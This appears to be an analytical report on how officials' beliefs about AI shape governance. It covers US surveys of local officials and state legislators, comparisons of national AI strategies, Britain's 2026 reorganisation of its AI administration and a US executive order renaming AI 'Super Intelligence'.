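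| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The two rounds surveyed different people, so they cannot show how any one official's views changed. But the 18-point rise in support for regulation is about three times what chance alone would plausibly produce in samples of this size. The second sample also contained slightly more Republicans, which should have lowered the figure. It is harder to attribute the rise to ChatGPT, because GPT-4, several image generators and heavy news coverage arrived in the same twelve months. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences. The results on effects up to 2100 call for a little more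 caution, because that question was also part of a separate experiment within the survey.

Across both years, 48% of the officials expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their communities between 2025 and 2050, and only 17% expected it to increase them. Far more of them supported helping people find other work than replacing lost income. Retraining for workers whom automation might displace had 76% support. Only 24% supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, and 58% opposed it. Wage subsidies to make up for falling pay also had more opponents than supporters.

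Democrats and Republicans differed less about what AI would do than about what the government should do about it. Politicians who expected the same harm often wanted different responses, probably because they had different beliefs about government. This counts against the view that beliefs about AI determine policy, but the change over time supports it. Republicans presumably did not become much fonder of regulation in general within a year, yet their support for regulating AI rose by 25 points as the officials' expectations of the technology worsened.

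These results are now mainly of historical interest, and most of the people surveyed had little influence over AI policy. More than half thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and a similar share did not feel well enough informed to make such decisions.

### What divides the parties

State legislators have more power over AI, and the United States has relied heavily on state laws because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Only 129, or about 2%, took part.

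Members of both parties in this small group said they were worried. Some 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When they had to choose between two statements, 73% picked the one calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one stressing its benefits for innovation. (Another 96% supported the "careful management" of AI, but it is hard to imagine who would oppose it.)

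The parties disagreed on questions about government power. Two-thirds of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support giving the government more staff and expertise in AI. The gap on staffing and expertise matters more for explaining institutions than the worry both parties share, because a testing body needs both.

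Jacobson and colleagues then examined four episodes of state lawmaking between 2019 and 2022 and identified four triggers that can turn AI into a partisan issue. One is how the problem is defined. An Idaho bill dealt with algorithms that help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Its supporters first argued that the algorithms might be racially biased, but some legislators denied that the problem existed. The sponsors switched to arguing that the public should be able to see how the algorithms worked, dropped the requirement to prove them free of bias, and won a unanimous vote.

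The choice of policy tool can also divide the parties. Illinois passed a law in 2019 that made employers tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and both parties supported it. Two years later, when legislators proposed requiring some of these employers to also report applicants' race to the state, a group of Republicans voted against it.

Who takes part also matters. In Colorado in 2021, ten insurance associations testified against a bill on insurers' use of AI, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and no academics appeared. The vote split along party lines. The next year, six academics supported limits on facial recognition in the state, the companies that sold the technology had few allies, and some Republicans voted for the limits.

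The last trigger is the policy area in which legislators place the issue. Each established area, such as policing or insurance, has its own experts, lobbyists and long-running disputes, which can carry over to AI. The Colorado facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which made it less like the usual fight over crime. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for deliberately seeking a more favorable policy area.

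The cases show convincingly that legislators' reactions depended on how others presented AI to them. It is unclear which trigger mattered most, because the Colorado bills differed in subject, witnesses and tools. All four cases were bills that passed, so the study could not include partisan fights that killed a bill.

Industry interests could also explain Idaho's bill, which appeared to be a victory for a shared belief in transparency. The head of the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail payments, was central to drafting it. Those companies lose business when courts release more defendants without bail, and the algorithms were meant to help courts do that, so the bill also protected an established industry.

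### Whether information gets legislators' attention

The survey of state legislators followed an experiment on the same population, described in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). In late 2021, the researchers worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email. Some versions told a story, some offered expert information, and the control versions only described the think tank. Each version also presented AI as either a matter of technological competition or an ethical issue. The researchers then recorded who clicked links to further material and who registered for or attended a webinar for legislators.

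Emails with expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and emails with stories raised it by 34%, so the two were about equally effective. The competitive and ethical presentations were also about equally effective. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories, one about the growing competition between the United States and China and the other about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

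Both percentages are relative increases, so the number of additional offices that engaged depends on how many would have done so anyway. If, for illustration, 5 in every 100 offices had engaged with the control email, expert information would have raised that to 6.4 and stories to 6.7.

The emails were randomly assigned, so their content almost certainly caused the difference. None of the surveys can establish a cause this firmly. But the experiment measured only attention. A click doesn't show whether a legislator's beliefs about AI changed, let alone their votes, and in many offices an assistant may have clicked.

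In the experiment, offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI engaged more, which suggests that outside groups have the most influence before legislators have taken positions. Offices in legislatures with more staff and money also engaged more. State capacity may therefore affect what policymakers believe as well as what they can carry out, and researchers who treat beliefs and capacity as separate explanations could miss this.

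### Reading beliefs from public statements

Language models now make it cheap to study politicians who don't answer surveys. An analyst tried to cover every member of the US Congress for a few hundred dollars and posted the results online in January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements about AI. GPT-4o then scored the statements on how seriously the member took AGI, how much they feared AI as a danger to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their position. On the China scale, 0 meant the member did not mention China or thought it irrelevant, 50 meant competition with China was one reason among several, and 100 meant it was the only reason.

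By this method, about 20 members took AGI seriously, and they did not come mainly from one party. Most of those with the greatest fear for humanity were Democrats. Members of both parties often brought up China, and the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to treat it as the only issue that mattered. The search found nothing substantial for 151 members.

Such scores are good for finding out who has said what, including people whom surveys rarely reach. Anyone could repeat the scoring every few months to see whether members change their language before or after an important vote. A change before the vote would be useful evidence that belief influenced the decision.

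They are much weaker evidence of what members think, since a senator who talks only about China may privately worry more about losing control of AI. The 151 missing members may have no view, or no reason to publish one, and leaving them out probably makes Congress look more interested in AI than it is.

The scoring adds its own errors. One Republican congressman was listed as taking AGI seriously because he said AI would probably be among the most consequential technologies of the century. That is a belief about AI's scale, and someone who thought human-level AI was impossible could easily share it. The analyst checked some of the quotations and scores by hand and found the scores reasonable but noisy. A proper test would have several people score a random sample of the statements without seeing the model's answers, and would remove names and parties first, in case the model relies on a politician's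 reputation.

### Who answers, and who pays

Small samples make some of these results much less certain than others. The margins below are rough 95% ranges that assume respondents were randomly selected from their group.

| Result | People who answered | Margin from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Local officials in 2023 who wanted AI regulated: 74% | 504 | ±4 points |
| State legislators who wanted to start regulating now: 65% | 129 | ±8 points |
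| Security professionals who put the risk at or above their own limit: 61% | 56 | ±13 points |
| Experts who saw a higher risk of biological weapons now or within three years: 70% | 25 | ±18 points |

Only the local officials were sampled at random, and some of those invited will still have declined. For the other groups, the uncertainty is larger than the table suggests. The 65% of state legislators who wanted to start regulating were about 84 people, or roughly 1% of all the legislators who received the survey. Jacobson and colleagues found that the respondents resembled state legislators as a whole in sex and length of service, though 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of all legislators. They could not compare the two groups' interest in AI, which is probably the most common reason a busy politician opens a survey about it.

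Self-selection was even stronger among the security professionals. More than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI important. This is a minor problem for some purposes, because officials who specialise in AI are likely to draft a new AI body's mandate, so their beliefs may matter more than a typical official's. But they don't usually control the budget, and the survey provides very little information about the people who do.

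People can answer strategically even when they are anonymous. An official who wants more money for testing AI has a reason to describe the government as unprepared, and 85% of the security professionals dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. Sixteen respondents answered in an interview, where people may want to sound responsible. Everyone also saw the possible answers in the same order, which can favour those near the top of the list.

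The Future of Life Institute paid for the security survey. It also organized a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely, so it has an interest in showing that officials are afraid. Nothing suggests that anyone altered the answers, and the full report gives space to respondents who dismissed AGI as hype. The interests of the funder and of the institute that ran the survey could more easily have affected which questions were asked and which answers were publicized. The title of the press release, for instance, comes from one respondent's written comment. Most of the errors in how the surveying institute and its partners presented the results also made respondents seem more alarmed, or keener on regulation, than their answers were.

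## What national AI strategies say and how they differ

The surveys of officials covered only Americans. To compare beliefs across countries, researchers mostly read national AI strategies, because so many governments have published one. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) reports a search of 205 countries that found 95 strategies by the end of 2025 and another 30 in preparation. These documents are convenient to compare because they are public and cover roughly the same topics. They are also easy to misread, because their writers know that companies, voters and foreign governments will read them.

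### Close reading for imagined futures

Some researchers read strategies for the future they describe, looking for what Sheila Jasanoff calls a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared vision of a desirable society that science and technology could bring about. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) ask questions such as who wins and who loses in the imagined future, whether AI continues earlier progress or breaks with it, and whether people can still steer it. They studied manifestos, but the same questions can be asked of strategies.

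For *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) read 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, nearly all from 2017 to 2020. They found much the same story in all four countries: AI is an unstoppable revolution, the nation must adopt it to stay competitive, nobody knows how it will turn out, and so leaders must act. They point out that this story is somewhat inconsistent, since an unstoppable revolution leaves little for leaders to decide.

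The futures that governments imagined differed much more. German officials wrote about AI in manufacturing and tied it to constitutional values such as self-determination. French leaders presented AI as a humanist project that would improve medicine and transport. The first Trump administration described a free market that would empower American workers. The Chinese government wanted AI to detect changes in group psychology early and help maintain "social stability".

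The four governments differed in what they wanted AI for. All of them described AI as an enormous change, so perceived scale doesn't help distinguish them, just as it didn't help distinguish the United States from Britain.

Some of those differences probably come from the types of documents in the sample. The French texts include a speech by President Macron, while the main Chinese text is a government development plan. In any country, a presidential speech would sound more philosophical than a development plan.

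Bareis and Katzenbach's most ambitious claim is that national AI strategies help create the futures they describe. A government announces a vision and backs it with money and rules. Companies and researchers then plan around it, and politicians stake their reputations on it. The vision starts as one option, becomes a promise, and eventually becomes a requirement that is hard to abandon, which Bareis and Katzenbach call lock-in.

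Bareis and Katzenbach's claim that a strategy's vision attracts funding is plausible, but they studied the texts and did not trace the spending. A strategy often presents the vision and the funding together, so the text alone cannot show whether the vision attracted the money or officials wrote it to justify spending they had already agreed to. Bareis and Katzenbach also note that new governments sometimes discard their predecessors' strategies, as happened in the United States after the 2016 election. A strategy is presumably easier to discard if it has not yet produced any spending.

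### Fear and hope in European strategies

*Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) examines how strategies appeal to emotion. It covers 22 documents, dated September 2017 to February 2020, from 21 countries in the European Economic Area (the European Union plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

Three narratives recurred in the strategies. First, drafters attached values such as fairness to AI, so that "good" AI meant AI that serves people. Second, they made the technology seem familiar through everyday examples and national pride. The Czech strategy, for example, mentions that a Czech writer coined the word "robot". Third, they combined fear with hope to create urgency, then told particular groups how to respond. The Belgian strategy opens with "We live in exciting times" and soon warns that Belgium may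 fall behind.

Bucher and colleagues quote fears of losing the technology race, mass unemployment, biased hiring software, privacy violations and the departure of skilled workers. None of these fears concerns a catastrophic risk. But governments wrote these strategies years before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what European ministers fear now.

Bucher and colleagues also used software to score each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Most sentences were neutral or positive. Austria and Iceland had unusually large negative shares, Germany's text was comparatively neutral, and Italy's had fewer but sharper warnings. These rankings are somewhat uncertain because the scoring tool was built for social media and could easily count a sentence about using AI to fight crime as negative. The researchers also read four of the strategies, including Italy's, in online translation, which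 may have changed how sharp Italy's warnings sound.

Their interviews are more useful for judging whether a strategy reveals what policymakers believe. One of the researchers sat on three drafting committees over six months, and the team interviewed three policy experts who had worked on several strategies. One adviser said the aim was "creating something like a political mandate for action" and complained about media "hysteria" over AI. Another recalled that one country's president imposed the rhetoric and that a different country wanted to present itself as the hub of its region.

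Drafters choose a strategy's emotional tone at least partly for its effect. Officials may write a cheerful strategy to avoid public panic, or an alarming one to win a bigger budget. Bucher and colleagues do not claim to know what the drafters felt, or what readers felt afterwards.

### What problem a policy is meant to solve

Policies can also be compared by how they define the problem they address. The political theorist Carol Bacchi developed questions for this about what problem a policy implies, which assumptions lie behind that view, and what it leaves out. Mark and Morison (2025) used some of these questions in *Governing AI Decision-Making* to compare the United States, the European Union and China. They looked at policy papers, proposed laws and official statements from 2020 to early 2025, focusing on algorithms that make or inform public decisions, so their evidence goes beyond national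 strategies.

| | Main problem | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| United States | An innovation gap: rules may slow the country down | Remove barriers and rely on voluntary standards and existing law |
| European Union | A trust deficit: people may reject AI that they don't trust | Set binding rules before harm occurs |
| China | A stability risk: AI may spread misinformation or unsettle public opinion | Develop AI quickly under state control |

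The American definition has lasted through changes of government. Mark and Morison trace it to a 1997 framework for electronic commerce, in which the Clinton administration declared that the private sector should lead. Joe Biden worried more about the harms of AI than Donald Trump did, but his administration also relied mainly on voluntary frameworks. This suggests that an inherited way of governing technology limited what Biden did, so it is better evidence for the influence of past policy than for the influence of either president's beliefs.

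Mark and Morison's account of Europe is somewhat circular, because they use a trust deficit to explain the AI Act but infer that deficit partly from the Act itself. The European Commission's 2020 white paper is better evidence, because it came before the Act and had "trust" in its title.

Mark and Morison also claim that all three have softened their rules since 2024 and now put innovation ahead of precaution. In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI. In Europe, the Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive within days of announcing InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI.

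If three governments that defined the problem differently really moved in the same direction, something they had in common must have caused it. Competition for investment seems the most likely cause, which supports rivalry as an explanation. Their different definitions could still explain why Europe has a binding AI Act to soften while the United States has no equivalent. Mark and Morison's evidence ends in 2025, and the trend has not been uniform since. The secret benchmark that Trump ordered in June 2026 added some voluntary oversight.

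### Counting what strategies contain

Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies by hand, recording whether each one contained a given goal, approach or principle. This method can cover many more countries than close reading, but it captures less detail.

| Element | Strategies that contain it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
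| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies focus on laws and regulation, so at least 39 commit to ethical AI without focusing on legislation. Faveri and Bhasin warn that such language may amount to "ethics washing", meaning ethical promises backed by little action. Some of these governments may instead have expected existing law or the European Union to regulate AI.

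The low figure for national security is weak evidence that ministers don't think about it. Governments often deal with military AI in separate defence documents, and Faveri and Bhasin excluded strategies for a single sector.

Faveri and Bhasin conclude that strategies have converged since 2020. Their data show clearly that strategies are similar, but less clearly that they have become more similar. The sample includes 18 strategies from 2019 and only five from 2022, and they acknowledge that raw counts can mislead when yearly numbers are small and uneven. Their coding also gives a single sentence about research the same weight as a funded research programme.

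### Four clusters in place of three models

Commentators often sort countries into an American model based on innovation, a European one based on regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. Antoine and Chalmers tested this division on the latest AI strategies of 56 countries in *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review, 28 May 2026). They used data from x.Machina, a database of AI policies that they co-founded.

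Researchers scored each strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. An algorithm then grouped countries with similar scores across all eight.

| Cluster | Countries that Antoine and Chalmers name |
|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation), the largest | Canada, France, Germany, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
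| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | Australia, Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Colombia, Denmark, Ethiopia, Ireland, Italy, Moldova, Sweden, United States |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | Argentina, China, Estonia, Greece, India, Japan, Lithuania, Peru, Singapore |
| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

None of the three supposed models (American, European and Chinese) matches a cluster. The United States is grouped with Britain and Australia, as one might expect, but also with Bangladesh and Ethiopia. European Union members appear in all four clusters. China is grouped with India and Japan, which are not usually described as following a Chinese model.

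Antoine and Chalmers explain that, of the three labels, "innovation" describes what a government wants from AI, "regulation" describes how it intends to govern AI, and "state-led" describes both. They therefore built two separate measures. Governance orientation is the balance between language about ethics and regulation and language about growth and innovation. Functional emphasis is how much a text stresses practical results, including growth, innovation, public services and data. China and Scotland differ on the first measure but are very close on the second.

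The two measures overlap because growth and innovation count towards both. This affects the map of countries more than the clusters, which are based on all eight themes.

A more important limit is that two governments can devote the same share of their strategies to ethics and mean quite different things by it. The EU's AI Act also applies in both Denmark and Germany, although their strategies fall into different clusters. Danish officials may have written less about regulation because the EU was already handling it.

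A country's place on the map also depends on which document researchers choose. Antoine and Chalmers used the American AI Action Plan of 2025, and they say that the administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere. The two documents had different purposes, so the difference in placement doesn't show that American beliefs about AI changed that much within a year.

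Clusters also depend on the themes researchers choose. In December 2023, Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* sorted 34 countries by six other attributes and gave Sweden and the United Arab Emirates identical profiles, while Antoine and Chalmers put them in different groups. Some of the texts may have changed between the two studies, but clustering software will also produce groups from almost any data, even when countries differ only by degree. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, may have a better description in its finding that governments combine similar elements in different mixtures.

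None of the eight themes covers catastrophic risk or national security, which is the biggest gap for studying how beliefs shape institutions. Two governments could be placed in the same cluster even if they held opposite beliefs about whether AI might escape human control.

### African strategies

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines safety in AI strategies from 13 African countries and the African Union, and in 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026. It distinguishes near-term risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and surveillance, from longer-term "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or states and advanced AI that pursues harmful goals.

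All 13 strategies put economic catch-up first, and all received the highest rating for their emphasis on development. Nigeria's government linked AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's wanted the country to become a hub for the continent. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, summed up the attitude when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

Attention to safety varied much more. Iluobe and Selvan rated it high in the strategies of Nigeria and Morocco and low in six others, including those of Egypt and Senegal. The strategies largely omitted structural risks. Where governments discussed safety, they almost always meant near-term risks, including effects on labour. Kenya's strategy, for example, treats the displacement of workers as a problem for government.

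One explanation is that safety is a luxury for governments short of money for hospitals and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but object that some harms have already occurred. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. They also argue that large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize.

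Another possibility is that African governments are concerned about structural risk but don't mention it in their strategies. A government that cannot influence how American and Chinese companies build frontier models may see no point in planning for the models' worst effects, however likely it thinks they are. We cannot tell from the strategies whether African leaders disbelieve in these dangers or feel unable to do anything about them.

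How much attention a country appears to give safety depends partly on the type of document rated. Nine countries appear in both sets of ratings. In four of them (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia), the strategy was rated higher for attention to safety than leaders' public statements were, and South Africa was the only country where the statements were rated higher. The gap was widest in Ethiopia, where the strategy was rated medium-high and the statements low. These are two researchers' judgements of a small sample, so single ratings could well be wrong. But the pattern is what we'd expect if specialists write strategies and politicians then talk about growth.

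### From the text to an institution

A country's strategy cluster is little help in guessing whether it has joined the international network of AI safety institutes. Founding members come from three of the four clusters: the United States, Britain and Australia from the growth-oriented group; France, Canada and South Korea from the largest group; and Japan and Singapore from the group that includes China. This is a rough check on whether governments with similar strategies build similar institutions. It is not a fair test of every typology, since this one leaves out the belief most relevant to a safety institute.

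Economic activity doesn't follow the clusters closely either. India and Japan are in the same cluster, but Brookings' *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them* found that India stands out in AI for finance, wellness and education, while Japan concentrates on robotics, manufacturing and transport.

National strategies are a poor guide to what governments believe, partly because governments copy one another. Bucher and colleagues found the same emotional storylines in country after country, and suggest that standard language protects officials from criticism. Faveri and Bhasin found that African national strategies closely match the African Union's, perhaps because governments with few AI specialists used it as a template. Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026) borrows openly, reviewing British, Danish, French and Singaporean strategies for practices that the Netherlands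 could adopt. Officials may sincerely come to share the ideas they copy, but a phrase used by ten governments is weaker evidence of their beliefs than it would be if each had chosen it independently.

Even the existence of a strategy may reflect outside pressure. In December 2018 the European Commission called on all member states to have one by mid-2019, and 2019 is the most common publication year in Faveri and Bhasin's sample. A European strategy from that year may therefore reflect the deadline rather than a belief that AI would transform the economy. Nine countries in the European Economic Area still had no strategy when Bucher and colleagues collected the documents for their study.

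Governments also write these strategies with foreign readers in mind. The Belgian strategy calls for "a strong Belgian story to share with the outside world". A government that hopes to attract investors has good reason to sound confident and ethical, whatever its ministers think. This may partly explain why so many strategies promise both leadership and responsible AI.

It is harder to say how often strategies go unfunded, because most of these studies analyze only the strategy documents. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often set goals beyond a government's capacity, but they did not measure what governments carried out. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) examines whether a strategy's policy instruments match its goals, which can reveal a badly designed plan but not whether a plan received a budget.

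*Generative AI-Making and State-Making* (Wang, 2025) compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore. Wang used leaders' statements since 2017 to judge how strongly they felt the international competition over sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to build or run AI under its own control. Wang then examined strategies, new institutions and how far governments had put them into practice. Wang found that governments whose leaders perceived sharper rivalry invested more in the state's ability to raise resources, direct industry, coordinate services such as research and education, and gather information.

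Wang's comparison is the most direct evidence here that a belief, in this case about rivals, led to institutions. But Wang chose four countries that had all strengthened their states in response to AI, so we can't tell whether leaders elsewhere felt the same rivalry and built nothing. Wang also used policy documents and official statements to measure both the perception of rivalry and the state's response, which makes some agreement between the two almost automatic. New institutions that actually opened are stronger evidence, if leaders talked about rivalry before setting them up.

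## Institutions built on beliefs about how much AI will change

Nearly all national AI strategies predict enormous change. But people who expect this can still disagree about whether it will take five years or fifty, and whether machines will eventually surpass humans. These questions should matter more for institutions than the shared prediction does, because the answers determine how long officials have to build an institution and how quickly it must act.

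### Normal technology, electricity or superintelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term includes major technologies. They argue that an invention changes an economy only after companies have turned it into products, people have learned to use them and organisations have rearranged their work. They expect each step to take time however fast the models improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, cites them for a similar point about danger, that a new capability helps attackers only if they can also overcome practical obstacles.

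Economists who call AI a general-purpose technology, such as Erik Brynjolfsson, also compare it with electricity, but they put more weight on the changes that must accompany the invention. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories. A government that accepts this can try to bring the gains sooner by paying for skills, power supply and data. Burnham seemed to have a similar idea in mind when he said in July 2026 that he wanted AI to "power a new industrial revolution" (UK government, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). The two views are close, and differ mainly over whether slow adoption is reassuring or a problem the state should address.

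People who expect superintelligence within years think the comparison with electricity fails because AI, unlike electricity, may be able to do the research that improves it, so each generation of models could speed up the development of the next. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of frontier AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects superintelligence soon and finds it hard to imagine humans controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Company leaders have a financial reason to describe their products as powerful, though it is less obvious why they would describe them as uncontrollable.

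Forecasts don't settle the matter. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time it takes to deploy a technology, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from asking about tasks in one question and occupations in the other. The forecasts are also old. The two dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and a new survey would very likely change them again.

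### What each view implies for government

None of these views comes with an organisation chart, but each makes some arrangements more sensible than others.

| Expected change | Where AI policy would sit | How fast a body must act |
|---|---|---|
| Normal technology that spreads over decades | Existing regulators and ministries, such as those for health and transport | Over years, as harms and benefits appear |
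| General-purpose technology that needs investment around it | An economics or planning ministry, or a unit that can direct several ministries | Over budget cycles, with steady funding for a decade or more |
| Superintelligence within years | Close to the head of government, with links to the security services | Within days or weeks, and before a model's release |

Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law and open an office to enforce it. If AI takes 30 years to transform the economy, the office will operate for 28 of them, but if the decisive changes take three years, it will operate for only one. So someone who expects the faster change has good reason to want an existing office with standing powers, even a badly designed one. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that annual assessments would be too slow for monitoring AI if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s.

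How much policymakers expect AI to change does not determine what task they give a new institution. Senator Bernie Sanders and President Donald Trump both talk about superintelligence, but Trump wants to promote it. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban it and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Alarm also doesn't always lead to a new department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, and all three put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department.

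### Britain's reorganisation of July 2026

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and within days had changed almost every part of Britain's AI administration. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divided its work among three others, including the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combined his own staff with the core of the Cabinet Office. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) and City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* describe where the main functions went.

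| New home | Functions |
|---|---|
| Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | AI Security Institute, new AI Taskforce |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | AI adoption and preparedness, emerging technologies, science policy, research funding, the Sovereign AI Fund |
| Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Government Digital Service, the government's AI incubator, oversight of the media regulator Ofcom |

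Burnham also promoted Kanishka Narayan, who had been a junior minister for AI in the abolished department. Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) compares the new post with senior AI positions in France and Canada. Its title slightly overstates the promotion, because Narayan attends Cabinet without being a full member.

Narayan explained the seat by the scale of the technology, connecting a belief to an institution more explicitly than ministers usually do. He called AI probably the most significant technology in human history and added, "That is why it is now at the UK Cabinet's table". Baroness Smith, who announced the wider changes in Parliament, gave a similar reason for moving AI to the centre, citing the "transformative scale of AI advances", as Computer Weekly reports.

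But the previous prime ministers believed much the same thing and organised government differently. Rishi Sunak created the science and technology department in 2023 so that technology would have its own voice in Cabinet. Keir Starmer, who said repeatedly that economic growth would depend partly on AI, enlarged it. Burnham broke it up on the grounds that AI and science affect every area of policy and shouldn't be kept separate. The same belief about AI's importance can therefore justify either giving it a department or spreading responsibility for it across government. Narayan's views can't explain the change either, since he was already responsible for AI under Starmer.

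Some of the reorganisation had little to do with AI. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, notes that an Institute for Government commission had recommended such an office in 2024. City AM's unnamed sources say the plan to dismantle the department began inside the Cabinet Office and that Burnham's team approved it later. The Cabinet Office may have wanted to recover the roughly 930 digital staff that, according to the Institute for Government, it lost to the department in early 2025. If so, it failed, because the Government Digital Service went to the culture department.

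Beliefs about AI help explain why Burnham put AI strategy and the AI Security Institute in the prime minister's office while sending science funding and digital services elsewhere. A general plan to strengthen that office wouldn't require it to include an AI taskforce. Even if officials there simply kept the parts they found most attractive, AI would have attracted them only if they thought it important.

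The new structure fits the electricity view better than the expectation of superintelligence. The Taskforce's remit is to improve public services and raise growth, and Burnham promised a ten-year plan for the country. A government that expected machines to surpass humans within a few years should be very reluctant to disrupt its AI staff for several months, but one consultant who works closely with the government told Ball he had given up on getting any work done before September or October. Research by the Institute for Government and the London School of Economics found that such reorganisations are usually poorly managed and always costly.

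#### Is anyone in charge?

Ball's main criticism is that Burnham risked "spreading it so thinly that no one is able to grasp it" by embedding AI policy across government. The reporting lines partly support this. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports to the prime minister. Narayan leads the Taskforce, but it also reports to him and to the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. It sits in the part of the office under Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* reports that Narayan divides his time between that office and the business department.

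Responsibilities overlap as well. The Taskforce leads on AI adoption in public services, but the incubator and the Government Digital Service, which would do much of the practical work, belong to the culture department. Ball points out that the digital service had its early successes in the 2010s because the Cabinet Office could force reluctant departments to cooperate. The culture department has much less influence.

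The government modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccines Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic, which Vallance helped to lead and which had clear authority from the prime minister. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because the vaccine team had one goal and its progress was easy to measure in doses. The Taskforce's goals of "growth" and "better services" depend on many departments, and it will be hard to tell how much of any improvement came from AI.

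Parliament also had trouble following the changes. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had to write to three departments about them in August, and Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes* (2026) summarises another committee's request for basic facts such as budgets and ministers' portfolios. Such questions are normal in the first weeks of any reorganisation and don't show that the new structure failed. Burnham's decision in November to chair a cabinet committee on AI may be more telling. He cited the danger of losing control as his reason, but a committee of ministers is also the usual way to coordinate a subject that several departments share.

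### The American order on "Super Intelligence"

The US government adopted the vocabulary of the most dramatic view of how much AI will change, but little of what that view implies. The White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, changed surprisingly little apart from the name.

*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, is the most useful guide to the order's legal effect. Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old one. Because the order reuses the 2021 legal definition of AI, the law covers the same systems as before. Wiley's summary lists no new regulatory powers or agency funding, and a president can't appropriate money by executive order in any case.

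| Feature | Change under the order |
|---|---|
| Name in new federal documents | Yes |
| Legal definition | Not yet; the science adviser must propose one |
| Agencies' powers | No |
| Budgets | No |

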